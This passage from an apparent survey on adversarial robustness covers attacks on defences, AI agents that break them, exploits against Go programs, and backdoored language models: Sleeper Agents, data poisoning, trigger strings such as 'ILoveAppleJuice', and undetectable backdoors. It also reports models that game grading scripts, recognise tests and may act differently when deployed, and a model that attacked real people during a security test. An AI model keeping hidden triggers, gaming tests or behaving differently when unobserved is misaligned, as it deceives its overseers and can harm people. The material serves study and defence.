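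They also had evidence that such models were not robust. Some chat models accept images as well as text, and attacks through the image succeeded every time. They conjectured that better optimizers would do the same with text alone, and later results suggest they were right. GCG, one of the attacks Paulus and colleagues used, succeeded on most harmful requests against one of their models before its safety training. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), fixed benchmarks often make defences for language models look stronger than they are, and strong adaptive attacks have succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences.

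### AI agents as attackers

On images, the search for errors has been automated for years, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that algorithms such as PGD, which need little compute, do it far better than any person could. An expert still had to work out why a defence resisted the search and what to change, but AI agents have started to do this too.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent, given a defence's paper and code, could write a program that produces adversarial images. The benchmark has 51 real implementations and 24 simplified ones from a student course. The team found 211 suitable papers with public code but could run the code from only 46. In the first results, from March 2025, the agent that did best on the real defences broke 21% of them. Another agent broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences.

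By July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that their best combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

Some of the implementations of the defences are simplified or poorly tuned, so breaking one does not prove that the original defence fails. Other researchers had already published attacks on several of the defences, and a model might have seen those attacks in training. But giving the first agents the published attack did not raise their success rate by much, so recall of those attacks probably explains little of the early scores.

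*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have also designed new algorithms for attacking language models, and that these outperformed more than 30 existing ones. Tramèr and colleagues' view that nobody can automate adaptive attacks was reasonable in 2020, but it no longer holds in general. This should help developers, who can now have an agent attack a defence before they publish it. If the agent's attacks fail, the result is still only an upper bound on the defence's robustness.

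### Which defences survived

Adversarial training largely withstood the tests that broke the other defences, so not every robustness result that rests on attacks can be dismissed. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed, and AutoAttack lowered the accuracy under attack of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

Adversarial training has probably lasted because it adds no component that obstructs the attacker's search. Following gradients still leads to errors in the trained network, though fewer of them, and Mądry and colleagues had checked for all five signs of gradient masking. Several of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had combined adversarial training with a new component. That component weakened the attack used in training, and the combined defence was often less robust than adversarial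 training alone.

Defences that mask gradients may still have some practical value. Breaking k-Winners-Take-All took about two million evaluations of the network per image, which a service could make difficult for an outsider by limiting queries. Athalye and colleagues give little weight to this extra computation, because a network makes the same errors whether an attack takes one second or ten. They are right when the claim is that a network resists attackers with full access, as it was in the papers proposing these defences. A developer who only wants to slow down outsiders could make a weaker claim and test that.

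According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still works against adaptive attacks, but it scales poorly to large models, does not protect against other kinds of change, and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. No current defence is robust in practice, provably robust, and efficient enough for the models people now use to interpret both images and text.

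## Superhuman Go programs that lose to unfamiliar play

Most image classifiers learn from photographs that weren't meant to fool them, so it is not very surprising that an attacker can fool them. Go programs, by contrast, learn by playing an opponent that tries to win and improves as fast as they do. This resembles adversarial training on a huge scale, and the best programs have been stronger than any person for years. In 2016 one of them, AlphaGo, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol four games to one. KataGo, a free program, is even stronger, yet it loses nearly every game to a program that amateurs can beat.

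In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. Good players can often tell whether a group is alive long before anyone could capture it.

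### What a program learns from playing itself

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses these numbers to build a tree of possible continuations. On each visit, it follows moves that the network rates highly and that have led to good positions so far, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network estimates the chance of winning there, and the search updates the average estimate for each move along the way. More visits usually make KataGo play better.

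KataGo trains by playing against itself. Its network learns to predict which moves the search prefers and which side wins. A better network improves the search, which then provides better moves to learn from. KataGo's training site lists more than 93 million such games in the current run, which began in 2020. These games cover almost none of the roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions. As with the cube of possible digit images, that matters little by itself, because hardly any of those positions would come up in a sensible game.

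Positions missing from a program's training games become a problem when an opponent can steer the game towards them. Suppose KataGo misjudges a kind of position that rarely occurs in its own games. In self-play, neither side exploits the mistake, so it decides almost no games and training does little to correct it. Matches against earlier versions will not reveal it either if those versions make the same mistake. According to KataGo's site, the ratings published there may be mildly inflated because the networks play only one another.

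There were still reasons to expect self-play to produce robust programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. They also cite Czarnecki and colleagues' argument that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

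### How much the best opponent would win

A player's exploitability is how much better the best possible opponent would do against that player than against perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, count a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. Perfect play holds any opponent to an average of 0. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. This player also averages 0 against a copy of itself, so self-play does not reveal any weakness. But an opponent who always chooses paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25. No other strategy does better, so the player's exploitability is 0.25.

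Go is too large for anyone to compute the best opponent against a program, so any opponent that researchers find gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability, just as an attack on an image classifier gives a lower bound on its worst-case loss. If two perfect players swapped colours after every game and there were no draws, each would win half the time. An opponent that wins 97% of its games against a program under those conditions therefore shows that the program's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

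### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for such an opponent by training a second program, the adversary, on games against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary had no access to KataGo's parameters, but it could run KataGo's network on any position, and its search used the network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned only from its own moves because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. The adversary started with random parameters and would have lost almost every game to the full program, so the team first trained it against an early, weaker version. As its win rate rose, they switched to later versions and then let KataGo search more.

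The first adversary exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without capturing them. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, territory containing those stones did not count, so the adversary won. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and needed 0.13% of the computation that had gone into training KataGo. It lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo patched with a rule against passing too early.

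The team then trained another adversary against the patched KataGo. This one gets KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring, with some of the adversary's stones inside, and then captures the whole ring. It needed about 14% of KataGo's training computation. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
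| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. The attacking program played only 50 games against KataGo at that setting, so its true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even the lower figure is very high for a program that plays Go badly.

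KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often does not lower the estimate until one move before it loses the ring. More search helps only to a limited extent because it depends on the same network. If each side had ten plausible moves at every turn, ten million visits would cover every continuation only seven moves deep. The search looks further ahead along the moves the network favours, but if those lines end before the capture, the network misjudges the ring there too.

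### A weak player with one good plan

Wang and colleagues tested their adversaries against people as well as KataGo, because a stronger player that beat KataGo would only have shown that KataGo was not perfect, which was already known. Both adversaries lost to amateurs. In two games recorded in *Human games*, Tony Wang, one of the researchers, beat the passing adversary by 314.5 and 253.5 points on a board with 361 points. Skilled play was supposed to remove cycles like this one, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

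The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People applied its strategy more flexibly. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used the strategy without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the strategy to beat several more programs.

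Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, meaning nine extra stones on the board before play began. In ordinary play, the best humans are the ones who need a handicap. A Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), says that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, starting each game with a two-stone advantage. People in the Go world had considered even one win a good result. In August Ke Jie, who had lost 3–0 to AlphaGo, said on a livestream that people could beat the strongest programs by "playing dumb", even while giving them nine stones, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). Ke was speaking informally and not reporting a test, but his claim fits Pelrine's results.

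### Three attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at just 32 visits per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

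Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and built two new defences. They had good reason to expect success, because people can explain the ring attack to a novice in a few minutes, an attacker can make only legal moves, and Go has no built-in conflict between playing well and being hard to exploit.

The KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024 had at least twice as much training on hand-built positions as the one from May 2023. The original adversary never beat this defence. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final version lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained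 against when it used at least 16 visits.

The third defence changed the network's design. Most Go networks are convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such networks might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is alive, and that this rule might fail on larger groups. Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which a single layer can pass information between any two parts of the board. Their program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. Although it had learned entirely from its own games, it still lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits.

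All three defences then faced new adversaries trained specifically to beat them:

| Defence | New attack | Win rate | KataGo-style program's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, adversary from the final round | 42% | 65,536 |
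| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4% | 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

Only the gift attack was a new kind. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move, so a group that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

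### Why the repairs did not cover other rings

The defended programs were robust to the attacks they had trained against, but this local robustness did not extend to ring-shaped groups in general. Rings vary in size, position, what lies inside them, and how many empty points each group has left. Tseng and colleagues found that these differences barely change how hard a position is for a person, who needs to learn only once that a ring can be captured like any other group. The networks apparently learned something narrower. An adversary needs to find only one kind of ring that the training missed, and once it wins reliably, it has little reason to look for others.

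Some of these rings begin with moves that are good in normal games. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page with game records from the project, the separately trained adversary starts by getting its opponent to form bamboo joints, an arrangement that is usually efficient because it connects stones firmly. Those joints later become part of the ring. A defence therefore has to recognise when a familiar shape has become dangerous, because avoiding unusual shapes is not enough.

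Because the vision transformer also lost, the convolutional design alone is unlikely to explain the weakness. The transformer misjudged rings even on boards as small as 11 by 11, so the problem is not just distance across a large board. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against an equally strong copy of itself may settle into a local equilibrium in which neither copy tries the long, initially bad-looking plan that would expose the mistake. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a comparable program differently, and they leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer would do better.

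### What the attacker needed, and what more search can do

These attacks require unusually good access. The adversary can practise as long as it likes against a program that never changes, and can query the program's network while choosing its moves. This is realistic for KataGo, which anyone can download, but less so for a private program whose owner limits the number of games or updates the network after losses. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences like these. But private programs can still be vulnerable even if nobody can train against them directly. People have also used the ring attack against FineArt and Golaxy, whose code is not public.

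Training an adversary takes much less computation than training KataGo, but still a substantial amount. The original ring adversary took about 2,200 days on one V100, a graphics processor common in AI research at the time, and updating it to beat the May 2023 network took about 1,150 more. The gift adversary needed 6% as much computation as the network it beat. For the program with nine rounds of training, the adversary from the final round needed 26% as much computation as the program, and the separately trained one needed less than 5%. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the project by the research organisation FAR AI, finding the new attacks took more computation than attacking an undefended KataGo.

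At low levels of search, nine rounds of adversarial training did not always make KataGo harder to exploit. The separately trained adversary reached a 60% win rate at 256 visits after 500 processor-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the original KataGo. The nine rounds helped much more when KataGo searched more deeply. Increasing the search from 512 to 4,096 visits cut that adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%, and training the adversary further did not bring it back up. The gift attack also worked less well against deep search. Search can therefore protect against particular attacks, especially after adversarial training, but the ring adversary from the final round still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, far above the 64 visits at which Tseng and colleagues estimate KataGo already surpasses humans.

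A more hopeful reading of the results is that the main obstacle is a shortage of different attacks to learn from, rather than the program's ability to learn. Learning to resist any one fixed attack took little computation, while finding the attacks took 18 times as much during the nine rounds. If researchers could find varied attacks with less computation, a program could train against many more of them, which Tseng and colleagues think might eventually make it fully robust. They also suggest training against a whole population of different strategies.

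### Repairs since 2024

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two network designs by alternating convolutional layers, which are good at local fights, with transformer layers that connect the whole board. They took 24 openings from Wang and colleagues' games that already contained rings and played each one 30 times against the original adversary. The attack succeeded in 70.4% of these games against a purely convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed network. The mixed network was also the stronger player in ordinary games.

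This is progress on known rings, but it is weak evidence about new ones. Ju and colleagues trained both networks on human games instead of self-play, and they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. That network still lost almost a quarter of its games to an old attack, and although the openings were chosen to be difficult, a better attack could win many more. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary before a new one beat it 78% of the time.

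KataGo has since adopted transformers. The announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, from the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports that the new networks are significantly stronger and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained adversary. They may well handle rings better, but higher ratings or wins against the 2022 adversary would not be enough to show it.

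## Planted failures that safety training and testing missed

Wang and colleagues proved that KataGo had a weakness by training a program that exploited it. If their search had found nothing, they would not have known whether KataGo was sound or the search was too weak. Researchers can plant failures to measure how often a method misses them. They train a model to misbehave whenever its input contains a trigger that only they know, and put it through ordinary safety training and testing. Then they use the trigger to check whether the misbehaviour remains. Carlini and colleagues' test cases with known solutions are similar, but a planted failure can also show whether training removes a problem.

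A model with a backdoor behaves normally without the trigger, so a test that never includes the trigger gives the same result as it would for a safe model.

### Training that never reached the trigger

The best-known experiment of this kind on language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), they trained models with backdoors that stayed dormant in normal use and activated on triggers that often looked innocuous. The backdoors could survive standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer. They could also survive adversarial training on prompts that made the models misbehave.

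In some cases, adversarial training made matters worse by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Suppose the trigger is a certain phrase, but the model at first also misbehaves on a few similar phrases. Testers who don't know the trigger may find the similar phrases, and training on them then removes that misbehaviour. The failure rate in tests drops to zero, but the model still misbehaves on the real trigger because the training never included it. Good behaviour on the tested prompts therefore doesn't show that the backdoor is gone.

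Hubinger and colleagues planted the failures on purpose, so their experiment shows that standard methods may not remove a hidden failure that already exists, but not how often ordinary training produces one. Planted failures may also be unusually hard to remove, because whoever plants one can choose a trigger that safety training will never include. An accidental flaw may affect many related prompts, which gives training more chances to correct it.

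### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

A developer who suspects that some training data is poisoned might test it by training a model on that data alone. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, show how this can fail. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of numbers, so the data contained no German. They trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German.

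Next they mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean ones, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when an ordinary question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or no name. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so longer training does not explain the result. In a separate experiment with 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and was zero when all or none of them were.

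Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression. Suppose a model predicts the German trait from the number task, with weight a, and the name Michael, with weight b. The task is the stronger signal, so it has a value of 3 and the name has a value of 1. Every poisoned example contains both, so the weights only have to satisfy 3a + b = 1. Training that favors small weights gives a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, which attributes 90% of the trait to the task. A question about something else that mentions Michael then scores only 0.1. Adding clean examples, which contain the task without the trait, forces a to 0 and b to 1, so the name alone is enough to predict the trait.

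Adding clean training examples also strengthened planted behaviour in very different settings. In one experiment, images of the digits 0 to 4 carried a white patch and were all labelled as 7. With 500 such images, a small classifier read 9.8% of patched images of other digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised the rate to 60.5%. In another experiment, the trigger was an instruction to do whatever would pass a grading script, and the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its tasks. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7% but left it unchanged under an ordinary instruction, so a test with ordinary prompts would have missed the change.

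Clean data helps if it contains the trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) replaced between 5% and 50% of the responses under a trigger prompt with clean ones, and this weakened the unwanted trait under that prompt in every setup. But a developer can do this deliberately only after finding the trigger.

The results also depend on the model. German appeared in at most 4.0% of Qwen's answers, even with twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean data. In one run with 100,000 poisoned lists, the rate for Gemma-3-4b-it, another small model, reached 74.0%. Testing the data only on Qwen would have underestimated the danger to Gemma.

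### Competitions to find the trigger

Since training may leave a trigger in place, another approach is to search for it. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. They gave participants all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and asked for the triggers for the other 80. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the two scores, each from 0 to 1. Recall measured how closely the submitted strings resembled the planted triggers, and the other score measured how closely the model's output matched the target when given those strings.

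The winning team scored 0.987 for forcing the outputs but only 0.167 for recall. Sentences picked at random from text like the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17, because they share some word sequences with the planted ones by chance. So the team could make the model produce almost any of the harmful outputs, but learned almost nothing about how the organisers had planted them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a retrospective on the challenge, suggests that this gap will grow with model size, but this has not yet been tested.

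Local search helps explain the gap. In the practice models, the planted triggers were not local optima, because small changes to a trigger gave strings that forced the output more effectively. A search that keeps moving to better strings would leave the planted trigger even if it started there. The organisers partly fixed this for the final round. If a developer trained a model to ignore every string such a search found, the planted trigger could still work.

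Maloyan and colleagues also report that the public version of GCG scored 0.068, while the winning team's adapted version scored 0.987. Someone who used only the public version might have concluded that the outputs were hard to force.

A competition had more encouraging results. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, planted one trigger in each of five copies of Llama-2, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, by poisoning 25% of the data for its RLHF training. Adding the trigger to any harmful request made the model comply. One of the 12 entries contained an exact copy of one trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", and missed only the final exclamation mark of another, "GlobalWarmingIsReal!".

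The two best teams looked for the triggers by comparing the five models. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token, and training on a trigger changes the numbers for its tokens. The winning team used these differences to cut about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models. The other team's comparison picked out "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real", and the team guessed the rest of the trigger. An auditor will rarely have several copies of a model with different backdoors, so a search would probably be less successful in practice.

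On one of the five models, the winning team found a trigger that shared no token with the planted one and produced more harmful answers. On the other four, no entry beat the planted trigger. Unintended triggers also make it hard to tell whether a suspicious string was planted. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that strong false positives make it difficult to catch most planted triggers without also flagging many harmless strings.

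### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Suppose a bank hires a company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the network on its own records and finds it accurate. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that the company could still have kept a way to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. Their two main constructions differ in how closely the bank can inspect the network without finding the backdoor. Both are guaranteed to escape detection by efficient tests, meaning those whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

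One construction uses digital signatures, which are made with a secret key and checked with a public key. The company gives the network an extra component that treats some minor details of an application as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the component sets the answer. Otherwise, the original network does. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the original and modified networks differ.

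If only one of 2¹²⁸ possible signatures is valid for each application, a trillion random tests a second for ten billion years would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it. The proof also covers searches more efficient than random testing, provided that one-way functions exist, which are quick to compute but which nobody can efficiently reverse. A bank that examined the network's parameters might notice the extra component but still couldn't produce an input that activates it.

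The other construction withstands even a full inspection of the parameters and training data, but applies only to simple networks. One example computes:

answer = sign of the sum over i of wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input, the gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The company follows the agreed training method exactly, but chooses the gᵢ so that, for a secret change k, each product gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), adding k to any input reverses the sign of every term, and so reverses the answer.

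Telling these numbers apart from ordinary random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers base post-quantum encryption on the same kind of problem. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard or that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on such assumptions.

The theorem also limits certification. Suppose an honest training method of this kind produced networks with no adversarial examples. A malicious trainer could produce a network in which every input has one, and no efficient test could distinguish it from the honest networks. An efficient certifier therefore couldn't certify the honest networks, because its certificates would distinguish them from the backdoored ones. Exact verification is still possible in principle, but it takes exponential time.

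These results assume a malicious trainer who knows cryptography, so they offer little evidence about accidental failures. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor in the random numbers would survive further training. They prove that the signature backdoor can, since any network can be rebuilt with one extra layer so that its gradients are zero and gradient descent leaves it unchanged. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) covers only part of the second construction and lists the reduction to the hard lattice problem among the missing parts. Nobody has yet shown an equally undetectable backdoor in a large language model.

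The bank could also defend itself without finding the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers for training and demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the training correctly, though this fails if the bank also needs the company to design the training. It could also average the network's answers over noisy copies of each application, as in randomized smoothing, but this works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor.

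### Searching for different failures

Most attacks look for the worst failure they can find, so repeated runs may keep returning to the same one. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, searched for variety instead. They divided prompts into a grid of 625 cells according to how indirect a request was and how much authority the speaker claimed. Their method, MAP-Elites, changes an existing prompt, finds the cell for the new one, and keeps it if it causes a worse answer than the prompt already there. Two other language models scored each answer from 0 (safe) to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a failure. Each method had 15,000 queries. These are the results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI:

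| Search method | Share of cells reached | Cells with a failure | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.80% | 3 | 0.97 |
| GCG | 34.72% | 0 | 0.50 |
| TAP | 25.60% | 68 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | 63.20% | 73 | 1.00 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.32% | 146 | 1.00 |

PAIR, TAP and MAP-Elites all found failures with the highest possible score, so a test that recorded only the worst result would have rated them equal. MAP-Elites found failures in twice as many cells as PAIR, although it reached far fewer cells. The GCG row may be unreliable, because for another model the paper lists more cells with failures than cells reached. On GPT-5-Mini, MAP-Elites reached 72.32% of the cells and no method found a failure. That is better evidence of safety than a single failed attack, but the map has only the two dimensions that Munshi and colleagues chose, so it would probably miss a backdoor that depends on the name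 Michael.

Another way to find variety is to keep the prompt fixed and sample many answers. If a prompt produces an unsafe answer 1% of the time, one sample will usually look safe, but 64 samples have a 47% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) of including at least one unsafe answer. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, save computation by starting many short answers and completing only promising ones that differ from one another. Their method matched the success rate of large-scale random sampling with 8% to 29% of the computation. The variety of the unsafe answers it found also made them more useful for safety training. Attacks succeeded 24% of the time after training on them, compared with 36% after training on randomly sampled ones.

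### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

If a model gets through a test of 1,000 prompts without a failure, the 3/n bound on its failure rate is the same whether or not it came close to failing. Jones and colleagues get more information from such a test by estimating the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to each prompt. They then use the highest probabilities to predict how much higher the maximum will be in a larger sample of prompts.

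The prediction relies on a pattern in the tail. If p is the highest probability of a harmful answer expected among n prompts, −log₁₀ p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The next values are 2.67 and 1.78, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. Small risks also add up, so if each of 10,000 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

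Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest values in each test and checked it against larger samples. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across their tests of the worst prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. This is a useful improvement because underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

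The forecast assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and that the tail continues smoothly. A backdoor can violate both assumptions. If no test prompt contains the trigger or anything like it, the measured probabilities may all be tiny and the forecast reassuring, even though the trigger works every time. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts. They also point out that optimizers, the main alternative, can miss global optima or find failures too rare to matter in use. Forecasting is therefore better suited to accidental failures that ordinary users encounter than to planted ones.

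### People the tests left out

Test prompts may also come from a narrower population than the system's users. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, 75 harmful requests from a standard benchmark in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, which by the 3/n rule puts its failure rate on such English requests below about 4%. Across the other five languages, it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts, or 9.3%. The English bound may well be right, but it doesn't apply to requests in other languages.

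The experiment is small, and another language model judged the answers without a check by native speakers. Some of the difference may come from errors in the translation or the judging. Still, each of the five languages had at least five unsafe answers, which more prompts in English would not have revealed. Gaikwad compares this to pulse oximeters, which manufacturers calibrated mostly on people with light skin. The devices missed dangerously low blood oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

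Gaikwad wants benchmarks to state which languages and settings they leave out, and wants people from those settings to help write the tests. Developers can also correct failures after users report them, but public records of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news. Developers are therefore less likely to hear about failures that affect people outside that coverage.

### Models that suspect a test

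Even a test with realistic prompts can mislead if the model treats it differently from real use. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that leading models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability, and that some of them reason about how to respond strategically. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, explains that a model able to deceive and to recognise a test could appear harmless in testing and behave differently in real use. The signs of a test would then work like a trigger for good behaviour, and more tests with the same signs would add little evidence. However, a model that can recognise a test might still act the same whether or not it suspects one.

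A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave badly. During a security test by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without a valid basis, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment when the model suspects a test.

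One response is to monitor models in actual use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. Monitoring removes the need to guess whether a test resembles real use, but it detects a failure only when one occurs, and it depends on being able to follow what the model is doing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested new models before release and found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models possible to follow are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

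## AI debate and equilibria tested only against small deviations

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly. Two systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, and the winner gets a reward. They keep narrowing the dispute until the judge has to settle only one small claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that submits a large change to a program. A second system objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the calculation and cites a software library's documentation. The second replies that the program runs on a different version of the library, so the judge only has to check which version the program uses.

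Researchers hope that honesty is the best strategy for both systems in an AI debate. But training improves each system in small steps, so training may stop where no small change helps either system, although a large one would.

### Nash equilibria and their local versions

Suppose a defender chooses x to keep a payoff f(x, y) low, and an attacker chooses y to make it high. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020) define four kinds of solution in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*:

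- At a Nash equilibrium (x*, y*), neither player gains by any change of strategy while the other stays put. In symbols, f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for every x and y.
- At a local Nash equilibrium, the same inequalities hold for every x and y within some small distance of x* and y*.
- At a global minimax point, the defender moves first and the attacker sees the move. The attacker's y* is the best reply to x*, and no other x would leave the attacker with a lower best payoff.
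- At a local minimax point, the same holds when both players can make only small moves.

The minimax definitions fit adversarial training better, because the attacker sees the finished classifier before choosing an attack.

Slopes and curvatures give a quick test for the two local solutions. Inside the allowed range, both players' slopes must be zero. Write f_xx and f_yy for the curvature in each player's own direction, and f_xy for how fast one player's slope changes as the other player moves. If x and y are single numbers and both slopes are zero, these conditions are enough:

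- local Nash equilibrium: f_xx > 0 and f_yy < 0
- local minimax point: f_yy < 0 and f_xx − f_xy²/f_yy > 0

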